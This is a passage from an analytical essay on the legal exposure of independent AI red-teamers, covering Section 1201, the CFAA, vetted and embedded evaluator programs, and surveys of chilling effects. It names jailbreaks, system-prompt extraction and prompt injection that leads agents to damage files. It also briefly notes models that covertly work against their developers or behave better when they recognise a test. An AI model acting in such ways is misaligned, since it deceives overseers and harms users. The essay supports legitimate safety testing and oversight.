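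To make the exemption useful, the NTIA proposed dropping the requirement of permission or a lawfully acquired device. Perlmutter had "significant reservations" about this proposal, which would cover testing on servers that the researchers had no legal right to use. She would have had to consider abuse, the company's cost of answering large numbers of test requests, and the effect on free or cheap services. She also declined to read the existing exemption for security research as covering biased output, partly because nobody had petitioned for that change.

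### How much the record shows about deterrence

The petitioners' best example of lost research was *Masterkey*, a study of jailbreaks. It left Baidu's chatbot Ernie out of its main experiments, partly because Baidu suspended accounts after repeated jailbreak attempts. The company's enforcement plainly shrank the study, but *Masterkey* does not say that its researchers thought about getting around the suspensions and held back for fear of the law.

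The artist whom Midjourney repeatedly banned was also a poor example. He opened two more accounts after the first bans and finished the project, and Perlmutter saw no evidence that the company had threatened him under Section 1201. She also questioned Longpre and colleagues' claim that such suspensions cost researchers hundreds of dollars, because they gave no source for the figure and did not compare it with a normal research budget.

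The Hacking Policy Council cited the same paper by Longpre and colleagues as evidence of the chilling effect itself. The paper in turn cited an earlier exemption for security researchers, OpenAI's accusation that the New York Times had "hacked" ChatGPT, and the pending petition. Perlmutter answered that people cannot prove they need an exemption by asking for one. The record also contained several studies in which researchers had jailbroken ChatGPT, Claude and Google's Bard without reporting any trouble.

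Those published studies leave out the people who gave up. Perlmutter partly allowed for this by accepting that petitioners need not produce a threatening letter. But she wanted at least one concrete case, and well-organized groups didn't provide one in a year of submissions. The record therefore supports the claim that account bans stop some research, but nobody has shown that Section 1201 does.

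She also refused because an exemption for conduct that is already legal could suggest that similar conduct without an exemption is illegal. If she had exempted "trustworthiness research" on hosted chatbots, a journalist or hobbyist doing the same thing for another purpose might have appeared to be breaking the law. Her explanation for refusing gave testers an official opinion that ordinary jailbreaking does not violate Section 1201, so HackerOne and the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, which had lost, called the outcome a partial victory.

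No court has to follow Perlmutter's opinion on jailbreaks, though, and she hedged it with "on this record" and "unlikely". Companies also still find new uses for Section 1201. Reddit, for example, sued the AI search company Perplexity and SerpApi, which collects search results automatically. Writing for the advocacy group EFF, Stoltz (2026) argues in *Anti-Circumvention Laws Raise the Cost of Knowledge* that the suit threatens research that depends on the open web. The dispute is about copying web content, so it does not contradict Perlmutter's view, but it would make a cautious university lawyer slower to call Section 1201 irrelevant.

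### The 2027 round

Perlmutter invited researchers to return with better evidence in the next round, which began in June 2026. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026), petitions were due by August 24. On October 28 the office published its notice of proposed rulemaking, which grouped requests for new or wider exemptions into ten classes. The office intends to recommend renewing every existing exemption except the one for repairing medical devices, which must go through the full process again.

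*The Copyright Office Renewed Every Repair Exemption but One* (Gayed, 2026), an investor newsletter article, mentions six of the ten classes: captioning, disc playback, smart TVs, two on video games and a broad one on repair. None of these covers AI research, though one of the other four could. The article also picks out the notice's remark that academics at nonprofit institutions may break locks to compile AI training data under an exemption they already have.

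Supporters of the proposed classes have until December 7, 2026 to submit evidence, and renewed exemptions will run from October 2027 to October 2030. If none of the other four classes covers AI testing, Perlmutter's opinion will probably remain the office's most recent position on it for the rest of the decade.

### What the Supreme Court left open

The CFAA is a harder test for the view that the law matters little, because its penalties are heavier and its central term, authorization, is vaguer. Even so, a series of court decisions has favored researchers.

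*Van Buren v. United States* (2021) concerned a police sergeant in Georgia who looked up a license plate in a police database for money. He was allowed to use the database but not for that purpose, and prosecutors said he had exceeded his authorized access. The Supreme Court disagreed, six to three. It held that a person exceeds authorized access by obtaining information from parts of a computer that are off limits to him, such as particular files or folders. His motive for looking at information he is entitled to see does not matter. The majority feared that the government's reading would turn millions of ordinary people into criminals for acts like embellishing a dating profile or using a false name on Facebook.

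If the same reasoning applied to chatbots, it would protect most testers. A researcher with an account is entitled to send messages and read the answers, and on this reading a company could not make that a crime by forbidding her to do it for safety testing. The Court also observed that the statute's definitions of "damage" and "loss" cover technological harm, such as corrupted files. That makes private lawsuits harder too, because a company that sues must show a loss of $5,000, and an embarrassing answer does not cause that kind of harm.

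But in a footnote the Court declined to decide whether closing a gate takes a technical barrier or whether a contract term is enough. For someone testing a hosted model, liability under the CFAA depends almost entirely on the answer. If only technical barriers count, OpenAI's ban on unsolicited safety testing has no bearing on the CFAA. If contracts count too, a company might change a few words in its terms to turn a rule about use into a rule about access, so that testers have no access to begin with.

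A trial court had already considered the question in a case brought by Christopher Wilson and Alan Mislove, computer scientists at Northeastern University. They wanted to create fake employers and job seekers on hiring websites to find out whether the sites' algorithms discriminated, but the sites' terms banned fake accounts. Fearing prosecution, they challenged the CFAA under the First Amendment. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020) the judge ruled that breaking a consumer website's terms of service does not violate the statute, so he did not need to decide the constitutional question. He did not think the terms gave people fair warning of a crime, because most sites' terms are long, obscure and liable to change. Under his reading, getting around a real check on identity, such as a password, would be a violation.

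*Sandvig v. Barr* is the American decision closest to the situation of an AI tester. Wilson and Mislove were academics who planned to open accounts under false pretenses to study how a company's algorithm behaves. But the ruling came from one trial judge and does not bind other courts, and the researchers waited almost four years for it.

The third case shows that favorable rulings on the CFAA do not protect against contract claims. hiQ Labs collected data from public LinkedIn profiles and sold employers predictions about which workers might leave. LinkedIn told it to stop in 2017, and hiQ sued. In 2022 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held for the second time that collecting data from public web pages probably does not violate the CFAA, because no one needs authorization to view them. Later that year the trial court found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's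 user agreement by scraping and by using fake accounts. hiQ accepted a $500,000 judgment and a permanent ban.

*hiQ* helps AI testers less than people often suppose, because the court's reasoning depended on the pages being public, and a chatbot that requires an account is not.

An older Ninth Circuit decision, *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), gives researchers even less reassurance. The court said that breaking terms of use is not enough by itself for liability under the CFAA. But Power Ventures did violate the CFAA, because it kept using Facebook's computers after Facebook sent a letter ordering it to stop and tried to block its access. A researcher who opens a second account after a ban and a letter is in a similar position. The Copyright Office says that opening the account is not circumvention, but it may still be a federal offense under the CFAA.

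So Perlmutter's separation between contract and statute does not carry over to the CFAA. A company's objections do not affect whether a tester has bypassed a technical protection under Section 1201. But liability under the CFAA depends on whether the company authorized her, and its terms, letters and bans are all evidence of that. A company that controls its platform more firmly may therefore have a stronger legal claim.

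### Whether a prompt attack is hacking

Kumar, Penney, Schneier and Albert set out the problem in *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research* before the Supreme Court ruled. They described attacks that researchers were carrying out on commercial machine-learning systems, such as copying a model by querying it many times, reconstructing its training data, or feeding it corrupted examples. Federal appeals courts disagreed at the time about what "exceeding authorized access" meant, so some of these attacks could be illegal in one part of the country and legal in another. The four authors predicted that the Court would read the phrase narrowly and argued that this would be better for security in the long run.

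They were right about the ruling. Yet three of them, Kumar, Penney and Albert, returned to the subject after language models arrived and still saw a reasonable case that prompt attacks violate the statute. The narrow reading had shifted the dispute to whether a model's refusal counts as a gate.

Perlmutter's description of how guardrails work is useful here, even though she was applying another law. If the system handles a jailbreak like any other message, the user has sent a permitted kind of input to a program they may use and got an answer its owner dislikes. They haven't entered a part of the computer that was closed to them. Kilovaty's comparison with rogue database commands is the best reply, but those commands return stored records that were out of the user's reach, while a jailbroken chatbot usually composes something new.

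On that reasoning, the legal risk depends on the kind of test. A researcher who gets a rude or dangerous answer has a good defense. One who extracts a system prompt or another customer's data has obtained stored information that the company kept from her, which is much closer to what *Van Buren* describes. Testing agents adds further risk because planted text may cause an agent to delete or alter somebody's files, and the CFAA separately bans intentionally causing damage without authorization. The Court did not interpret that ban in *Van Buren*.

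| What the tester does | Section 1201, in the Register's view | CFAA |
|---|---|---|
| Hacks a login system | Could apply | Applies |
| Uses her own account in ways the terms forbid | Does not apply | No, according to *Sandvig*; *Van Buren* left the point open |
| Opens a new account after a ban and a warning letter | Does not apply | May apply, given *Power Ventures* |
| Talks a model past a refusal | Unlikely to apply | Disputed |
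| Gets a model to reveal its system prompt | Unlikely to apply, though the NTIA disagreed | Disputed, with a stronger case for liability |
| Plants text that makes an agent damage files | Not considered | Disputed, and the ban on causing damage may apply |

The view that the law is a minor obstacle therefore holds up well for the most common kind of test, in which someone with a valid account tries to get forbidden output, but less well for leaks and agents, which security researchers tend to care about most.

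### Claims that survive a narrow reading

A tester who is safe under both federal statutes still has to consider state law. Every state has its own computer crime statute, and some are broader than the CFAA. In *United States v. Christensen* (2015), the Ninth Circuit held that California's statute does not require unauthorized access. A person can violate it by knowingly accessing a computer and then taking or using data without permission. The same court narrowed this in *Oracle v. Rimini Street* (2018), holding that a company did not violate the statute when it downloaded material it was entitled to have by a method that Oracle's terms prohibited. That ruling should help a tester whose only offense is her method, but it does not obviously help one who obtains a system prompt.

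Trade secret law is similarly uncertain. Park and Albert doubt that it applies to a researcher without inside information, and for most tests they are probably right. But in *Compulife v. Newman* (2020), another federal appeals court held that collecting a very large number of insurance quotes by machine could be misappropriation, even though anyone could look up a single quote for free. A company might make the same argument against a researcher who sends its model thousands of requests to reconstruct something the company keeps secret.

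One lawsuit combined several of these claims. OpenEvidence runs a chatbot that answers doctors' medical questions. In February 2025 it sued Pathway Medical, a Canadian competitor, in federal court in Massachusetts. It alleged that someone at Pathway had signed in with a medical professional's identification number that was not his own, then used prompt injection to extract the system prompt. OpenEvidence claimed trade secret theft, violation of the CFAA and breach of contract.

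OpenEvidence's complaint against Pathway shows what a company's lawyers are willing to argue, and a researcher who extracts a system prompt could face the same claims. But it is poor evidence that companies will sue researchers, because Pathway was a commercial rival with an obvious use for the information. Because Pathway allegedly used a false identity, OpenEvidence can also argue that Pathway never had valid access. A court could then find a CFAA violation without deciding whether the prompts themselves were hacking.

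Disputes over who may authorize an AI system's access have begun to reach the courts. In November 2025, Amazon sued Perplexity over a shopping agent that entered customers' Amazon accounts with the customers' permission but, Amazon said, without Amazon's permission. Someone who tests agents may face the same difficulty, because an account's owner and the company that owns the computer can disagree about whether to allow access.

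A company can impose legal costs on a researcher even when its claim is weak. X, formerly Twitter, sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate in July 2023, after the nonprofit had published critical reports about hate speech on the platform. X claimed that the center's scraping of posts breached its terms and that the center had violated the CFAA. The judge dismissed the case in March 2024 and wrote that X was punishing the center for its speech. The ruling came quickly by the standards of American litigation, but the center still had to pay for eight months of lawyers' work, and X appealed.

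In the model, this means that a researcher has to pay part of L once someone sues her, even if she broke no law. If D is the cost of defending a case and L now covers only damages and penalties, her expected legal loss is closer to p × (D + q × L). Suppose p is 5%, D is $60,000 and L is $140,000, so that D and L add up to the $200,000 in the earlier example. If q is one half, she expects to lose $6,500. If a court made it certain that her test was lawful, she would still expect to lose $3,000, unless the ruling also discouraged companies from suing.

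It probably would discourage them, since a company gains little from a case it is sure to lose and may look foolish for bringing it. But the figures also support the other side of the argument, because they depend on p. If companies almost never sue people for testing chatbots, D hardly matters either. When p is 0.5% and q is one half, the expected loss falls to $650, far below the $4,000 the same researcher expects to lose from a ban.

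## The case for letting developers choose who tests

A company can remove the risk of a ban, and most of the legal doubt, by approving a researcher before she starts. OpenAI and Anthropic give this approval, called vetted access, to people and organizations they choose. Some of their reasons for being selective support much more restriction than others.

### Why a company wants to know who is testing

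Anyone can claim to be a researcher, including a fraudster whose account has just been flagged. Asking for a name, an employer and a plan beforehand takes less work than investigating such claims after a jailbreak has worked. It also lets the developer tell its monitoring team which alarming traffic to expect.

Some outputs are dangerous no matter who obtains them. If a model gives a tester workable instructions for a biological weapon, thieves could steal them from her files, however good her intentions. Hobbyists are probably easier targets than specialist organizations, and even specialists get attacked. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models and recently raised commitments of about $71 million, disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys in 2026 and later probed its public infrastructure. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive, and the key gave access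 only to public models.

Live systems also hold other people's data. A tester who tricks an agent into handing over a stranger's email has breached the stranger's privacy even if she deletes it at once. A company can give an approved tester a separate copy of the system filled with invented customers. (A careful outsider can often get much the same protection by testing only between accounts she owns.)

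Finally, a company that chooses its testers can show them more than any customer sees. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Anthropic instead gives chosen evaluators deep access and has them share "evidence and reasoned conclusions" with the public.

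Apollo Research, which tests whether models secretly work against their developers, thinks outside testers need such access. Its *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the attack on Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development. A model can do damage inside the company before its release. The risk also depends heavily on the company's monitoring and procedures, which testers can't examine through a chatbot. A model may also behave better when it recognizes that it is being tested.

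This is a very good argument for vetting people who look at a company's internals, but it is no reason to forbid everyone else to test the public product. Anthropic could show METR its training records and still let a graduate student try to jailbreak Claude. A company does have reason to keep strangers from running tests on the product that could produce dangerous outputs or expose other people's data, but those risks have little bearing on a test of whether a chatbot gives biased hiring advice.

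### Approval before the autumn of 2026

OpenAI says it has supported independent evaluations of unreleased models since GPT-4, which came out in 2023. In September of that year, it also invited individuals to apply to its Red Teaming Network. It looked for people with expertise in a relevant field and no conflicts of interest, and wanted a range of countries and languages represented. OpenAI paid members for their work and let them publish their own research, but warned that red teaming projects often involved non-disclosure agreements or stayed confidential indefinitely.

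Other schemes give approved people something narrower. OpenAI and Anthropic have both offered researchers free credits for using their models, which makes a study cheaper but doesn't in itself permit jailbreaking. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, launched in February 2026, lets security professionals verify their identity so that the company's safeguards interfere less with their defensive work. That mostly helps people who use a model to test other software, rather than people who test the model itself.

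OpenAI has used established organizations to test for the most serious risks. In Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), it named the US and UK governments' AI safety institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs as outside testers. It had given assessors early versions of o3 as well as the final release candidates.

Developers that took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* supplied their most capable internal models and non-public information about how they used and monitored AI, but kept control over what the public learned from this material. METR wrote a private report for each developer, and wrote the public version only after the developers had approved what non-public information it could disclose.

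### Examiners inside the building

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on every leading AI company to give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", and committed Anthropic to doing so. Sam Altman of OpenAI made a similar pledge on September 12.

Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on October 15. Six METR employees received company equipment, desks and access to internal tools similar to what Anthropic's own risk assessment teams have, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR publishes its own findings, and Anthropic can't veto them. But Anthropic can require redactions in categories set beforehand, and it decides whether a passage falls into one of them. The categories include customer data, legally privileged material and information about model architecture, according to Сизов's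 *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026). METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

OpenAI followed on November 16, naming four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research will look for signs that models covertly work against their developers. METR will examine misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will review OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar problems. Goodfire will study what happens inside the models as they train.

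Apollo Research and Transluce accepted quite detailed terms. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that OpenAI must approve each member of the team and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce may ask for more access during the pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to give it. Disputes can go to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the unredacted findings.

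*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes an extra condition that applies to Apollo Research. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but it can't request redactions simply because a finding is unfavorable.

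| Assessor | Size and length | What the company can keep out of print | What the assessor can say about that |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff | Anything in the preset categories | Whether it thinks a redaction was justified |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six staff for four months | Confidential information, and unconfirmed remarks by employees | How redactions and refusals to confirm limit its conclusions |
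| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December | Non-public information, and all results on internal-only models | Which requests OpenAI declined, and whether restrictions affected its conclusions |

OpenAI can also affect when assessors publish. Constantin (2026) reported in September, in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, that the company wants assessors to allow time for fixing a problem before they publish it. This is customary in security research, and an unaffiliated tester would often agree to it too.

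The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is harder to defend. Apollo Research's main argument for testing inside AI developers was that serious risks can arise before a model is released, and Transluce can't report publicly on a model at that stage. The board committee will see those results, which is better than nobody seeing them, but the public will have to trust the committee.

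Several safety researchers said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that OpenAI had fallen well short of Altman's pledge. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two seem to be allowed to talk to employees. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to staff who aren't on the approved list.

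### Can an examiner be independent of the company that picked it?

SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research center with some of those employees. Gyges thinks the rules for financial auditors would probably force METR to step aside. Gyges also rejects the bank comparison, because a bank can't dismiss its regulator, whereas Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority whenever it likes.

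Money is a smaller problem for METR than one might expect. It took no payment from Anthropic for an assessment it published in November, apart from free use of the models, and Transluce isn't accepting payment from OpenAI beyond computing costs and workspace. Anthropic does pay the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, but said when it announced the arrangement that pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). It has promised a proposal by December 15 on how governments could support such evaluators.

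Goodfire looks the least independent. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement resembles contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal counts somewhat in Goodfire's favor, but most other industries would not consider an examiner independent if the company it examines had tried to buy it.

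METR's published work is the best evidence against Gyges. Anthropic had concluded that its July models posed low catastrophic risks and had not reached its early warning threshold for automated AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risks were low but considered it plausible that the models had crossed the threshold. A captive examiner could easily have avoided saying so.

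On the same day, though, METR published a report that shows how little readers may be able to check. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, a much broader right than redacting the preset categories it described in October. It removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, and it listed which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

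Readers therefore know that something is missing and roughly what kind of thing it is. This helps guard against a company that wants to bury one bad result, but not against one that avoids inviting its harshest critics, because an evaluator who was never let in has no redactions to disclose. Transluce is also under some pressure to stay on good terms with OpenAI, because the two intend to follow the six-week pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details. Transluce may well be strict anyway, but nobody has yet seen what happens when an evaluator chosen by the developer finds something that should stop a profitable release.

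### How much a small group can find

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's assessment took the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time for eleven weeks. METR held about fifteen interviews and went through internal data, which no crowd of customers could have done.

For flaws in a public product, having few testers matters more. In the earlier example, 80 honest testers with a 2% chance each of finding a flaw would all miss it about 20% of the time. A team of 15 experts would do about equally well if each had a 10% chance. Experts with inside access might well be five times as likely to find a flaw as the average volunteer, so a developer can reasonably argue that the testers' skill makes up for their small number.

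But that calculation assumes that the experts' chances of finding the flaw are independent. If none of the 15 speaks a language in which the guardrails fail, they will probably all miss it. Teams that share methods and professional networks are especially likely to miss the same flaws. A second group also can't easily check their work. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, has warned that evaluators' inconsistent methods make results hard to compare, and that repeating a test may require the model's weights.

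OpenAI's first embedded assessments concentrate on how models behave during training and internal use. None of them is meant to test whether a customer can jailbreak the released chatbot or whether a malicious web page can make an agent leak somebody's inbox, so the embedded teams can't replace the outsiders who test for that now. Transluce says embedded assessments "cannot supplant" other forms of public oversight, and it supports wider access for other researchers.

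### Researchers whom nobody invites

Unlike an organization, a hobbyist who has found one odd behavior can't negotiate access, redactions or an appeal to the board. A company may also spend more on checking her background than it expects her finding to be worth. If she lives abroad and has to work on site, she may need a visa and weeks of leave to do what she could have tried from home in an evening.

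Developers can answer that vetting doesn't have to be this strict. OpenAI took individual applicants for its 2023 network and sought geographic variety, and a British government institute was among the testers of o3. A company could run light checks for harmless tests and strict ones for dangerous subjects. That would help people who know in advance what they want to test, but it would be less help to someone who stumbles on a flaw while using the product, because she has already broken the rules by the time she thinks of applying.

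### What a background check can and can't reveal

OpenAI's screening can find a criminal record or a conflict of interest, but it can't show what an applicant with a clean record intends to do with a valuable flaw. Someone who was honest when she applied may also be tempted later.

Approval can deter a malicious tester even if it doesn't reveal her intentions, because it makes her easy to find. The attacker in the earlier example expected to gain $50,000 and faced a 0.3% chance of losing $500,000. Suppose a verified name and logged company equipment raise that chance to 20%. Her expected loss is then $100,000, so exploiting the flaw is no longer profitable.

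An attacker can avoid vetting by opening an ordinary account under a false name. Vetting therefore keeps most attackers away from a company's internals but leaves them on the public product. In the earlier example, 40 honest testers and 20 attackers remained after legal risk drove others away. If the company brings back ten of the missing honest testers by approving them, the malicious share falls only from 33% to 29%, and the other 30 honest testers are still missing.

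## How legal risk changes what researchers do

The 40 honest testers who left in that example were hypothetical. Evidence about real researchers comes almost entirely from people who test ordinary software and online platforms. It leaves little doubt that legal risk stops some of their work, but it is much less clear how much it stops, or whose.

### Dropped projects and cancelled talks

Park and Thomas carried out the most thorough study so far. They interviewed 36 researchers who had dealt with legal risk in the United States or Britain. The researchers described 130 projects and incidents from more than three decades. Park and Thomas also spoke to 8 lawyers and other professionals who together had helped thousands of researchers. The interviews took 54 hours and ran from November 2024 to January 2026, according to *Above the Parapets*, a summary by disclose.io, a group that campaigns for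 legal protection of security research.

Researchers described abandoning projects and withholding results, and some now avoid whole areas of research. "I just bowed and pulled the talk, simple as that," one said. A researcher who had received legal threats over graduate school work expected to be "sued into oblivion" and lost weight from fear. At least one of the researchers spent many months in jail.

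Others carried on, and some of them felt a duty to report flaws, including those they had found by accident. One interviewee thought nobody could have a career in security research without taking some risk, because "there's just not enough legal certainty".

How Park and Thomas recruited interviewees limits what the interviews can show. Park, in *Research on legal risk experiences*, asked to hear from anyone who had "experienced legal risks under US or UK law", even if they had only had to think seriously about them. A researcher who never thinks about the law had no reason to reply, so we can't use the interviews to estimate what share of researchers hold back. The interviews may also miss some of the people legal risk affected most. Someone who left the field ten years ago probably didn't see the request, and someone who chose a safer thesis topic may not think of that as a legal experience.

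Park and Thomas's interviews are still good evidence that the chilling effect exists. Perlmutter refused an exemption for AI research partly because its supporters could not name one abandoned project, and the interviews include first-hand accounts of abandoned work. But Perlmutter was asking specifically about Section 1201 and AI, and a skeptical official would struggle to check anonymous accounts that leave out identifying details.

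### Contracts ahead of statutes

Pisaniello and colleagues report that interviewees named contract law as a source of legal risk far more often than anything else. The CFAA came next, followed by the copyright act that contains Section 1201, defamation, the Computer Misuse Act and fraud. How often people mentioned a law may not reflect how much it frightened them. Almost any test of an online service involves its terms, so contracts were likely to come up often. The CFAA affects fewer projects, but violating it can lead to prison.

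The ranking fits the view that the federal statutes are not the main barrier. It fits less well with the claim that ambiguity drives careful testers out, because a contract can forbid testing in plain words. Pisaniello and colleagues write of "possible violations" of terms that are "extensive and onerous", which suggests that researchers found the terms both strict and hard to read. But they don't separate researchers who stopped because they couldn't tell what the rule was from those who understood it and obeyed.

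Some older interviews come closer to isolating the effect of uncertainty. In 2018 the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital rights group, published a study based on interviews with 20 researchers and hackers. Half were academics (Schneier, 2018, *The DMCA and its Chilling Effects on Research*). CDT's Joseph Lorenzo Hall and Stan Adams asked the first few participants to suggest others (Help Net Security, *How security researchers deal with risks stemming from their activities*), so many of the 20 may have known each other.

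Gizmodo's *New Study Makes Clear Just How Risky It Is* reported that nearly half of the researchers called the copyright act a significant legal risk. Most of those who raised it were confident they could tell when their work fell under the act, but few knew what it allowed them to do or what might happen if they got it wrong. At least one said this uncertainty discouraged them from considering such work. This is direct evidence that ambiguity itself can deter a researcher, though it may come from a single person.

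CDT also found that researchers reacted to the same uncertainty in opposite ways. Some avoided any product with terms of service because they thought breaking the terms could lead to prosecution under the CFAA. Others believed the terms were unenforceable and went ahead. When the law is unclear, who does the research seems to depend partly on what researchers believe about the law, so a skilled tester who fears the CFAA may stay out while a mediocre one who has never worried about it continues.

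Court rulings and government policy have moved in researchers' favor since then. But some of the people Park and Thomas interviewed doubt that the improvements will last, since many rest on informal decisions or nonbinding guidance. The law on contracts may be shifting too. *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* notes that lawyers for researchers have found ways to contest how far a website's terms reach, though the results are still uncertain.

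### Keeping a flaw secret

A researcher who fears the law can also keep testing but stop reporting, which Park and Thomas call stockpiling. Security researchers have long done this. In their 2017 paper *Quantifying the Pressure of Legal Risks on Third-party Vulnerability Research*, Gamero-Garrido, Savage and colleagues surveyed 110 people who look for security flaws. One said, "I sat on a vuln for a decade", and another had destroyed the notes and moved on to something else.

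CDT found that nearly every documented case of a researcher being treated badly involved disclosure. Reporting therefore carries more legal risk than testing, so it is sensible for researchers to stay silent about what they find.

Honest testers' decisions to stop reporting flaws matter for adverse selection because a count of testers would not show them. If ten honest testers keep working but stop telling the company what they find, the company loses as many reports as it would if all ten quit, and ten people know about flaws that nobody is fixing.

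People who stockpile flaws become targets for theft, bribery and coercion, Pisaniello and colleagues warn. A stranger offered one interviewee a large sum for their collection of flaws and their silence. The interviewee says they didn't sell but considered it, because the money could have moved their whole family to a better neighborhood. disclose.io, summarizing the same study, mentions three such offers and says that stockpiling is happening "at scale". Even one offer is worrying, but the study can't establish how common stockpiling is, because it relies on 36 interviews with people chosen for their experience of legal risk.

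The offer also shows that the selection model simplifies by treating honest and malicious testers as fixed groups. A researcher who would have reported a flaw if the legal risk were lower may instead keep it for years, run short of money and sell it. If that happens, legal risk increases the number of people who profit from flaws as well as reducing the number who report them.

Some researchers limit their legal risk by reporting anonymously or through a go-between. A few in the 2017 survey had done this, including one who gave the data to a journalist. The flaw can still get fixed, and the researcher gives up only the credit. Staying anonymous is harder for someone who tests a hosted chatbot, because the company could search its logs for the jailbreak described in the report and find the account that used it.

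Researchers may also stay silent in public because they have signed confidentiality agreements. In *Legal Restrictions on Vulnerability Disclosure*, Schneier quotes a talk description warning that companies sometimes accept reports only from people who sign these agreements, which can bar them from ever sharing their findings. Users and other researchers then don't learn about the flaw, but the company does, so the researcher isn't stockpiling it.

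Withheld flaws may be getting harder to keep secret. disclose.io's summary cites Anthropic's report that AI had found 1,596 vulnerabilities in 281 open-source projects, of which only 97 had been patched when Park and Thomas wrote. One researcher's silence delays defenders by a month if a friendly AI tool finds the same flaw next month, but it harms them much more if an attacker's tool finds it first. The low number of patches also suggests that, for some ordinary software, defenders are short of people to fix flaws rather than people to report them.

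### How often threats work

A survey can estimate a rate better than interviews can. *Under Pressure* (Doe and Whittaker, 2026) reports a survey, conducted between December 20, 2025 and January 18, 2026, of security researchers and journalists who cover security. "Dissent Doe" is the pseudonym of the journalist behind DataBreaches.net, and Zack Whittaker writes a security newsletter. The results look quite different from those of the 2017 survey.

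| | Gamero-Garrido and colleagues, 2017 | Doe and Whittaker, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 110 vulnerability researchers | 90 security researchers and 22 journalists |
| How they heard of the survey | Emails to people on security mailing lists, asking about "challenges" | Public posts asking about threats |
| Had received a legal threat | 22% | 52% of researchers, 55% of journalists |
| Faced a lawsuit | 2 people | 8% of those who reported legal threats |
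| Effect on their work | 38% had avoided a target because of legal concerns | 37% of those threatened had retracted or changed something |

The surveys don't show that threats more than doubled in nine years, because they recruited people differently. The 2026 posts asked about threats, so people with a threat to describe had more reason to answer, whereas the 2017 invitation didn't mention the law. Doe and Whittaker expected this bias and were surprised that 23% of their respondents had never been threatened by anyone. The 2017 survey is also weak because its results include only 8% of the people invited.

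Doe and Whittaker also state that 69% of respondents, or their employers, had been threatened with legal action, which seems to contradict the table. The 69% is probably a share of the 86 people who had received a threat of any kind. Together, 52% of the researchers and 55% of the journalists come to about 59 people, which is 69% of those 86 but only 53% of all 112 respondents, so 53% is the figure to use for the whole sample.

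Of the people who received a legal threat, 63% neither retracted nor changed their work. The survey asked whether people had ever given in to a threat, and 42% of those threatened had received at least three. Someone who resisted four threats and gave in to the fifth would therefore be counted in the other 37%, so that figure doesn't measure how often a typical threat succeeds.

Legal threats seem to work better than threats from criminals. After a criminal threat, 85% of researchers left their findings unchanged, even though some had received death threats. Doe and Whittaker suggest that many didn't find the criminals credible. A letter from a law firm is easier to believe, and it may go to an employer who has little interest in fighting it. In some cases the employer, not the researcher, decided to retract. One researcher who delayed publication explained that the company "didn't want to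 deal with legal intimidation".

In the 2026 survey, 44% of respondents also reported that fear of threats had affected their work. This figure does not isolate the effect of legal threats, because the question covered threats of every kind. Some of those 49 people may have feared a ransomware gang rather than a lawsuit, and some were journalists. The questionnaire also had no question about unclear law. One respondent raised the subject, and Doe and Whittaker replied that a future survey could include it.

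Retractions also miss much of the chilling effect, because researchers can't retract projects they never started. The 2017 question about avoided targets captures this better. The researchers listed the legal reason alongside four other possible reasons for avoiding a target, such as a lack of computing equipment, to hide which one interested them. People were one and a half times as likely to agree strongly with the legal reason as with the average of the other four. Even so, more people strongly disagreed with the legal reason than strongly agreed, so the law was a major obstacle for a minority and no obstacle at all for many others.

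The answers aren't entirely consistent. A quarter of the respondents who said they had never feared legal action also agreed that legal concerns had made them avoid a target. They may have misread a question, or avoided risky targets so carefully that they never had anything to fear.

Legal threats deterred some researchers but not others. Of the people in the 2017 survey who had received a threat, half strongly agreed that legal concerns had put them off a target, but 29% strongly disagreed. One wrote that the threat "was meant to scare me into shutting up", so they "did the exact opposite".

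### Threats on the public record

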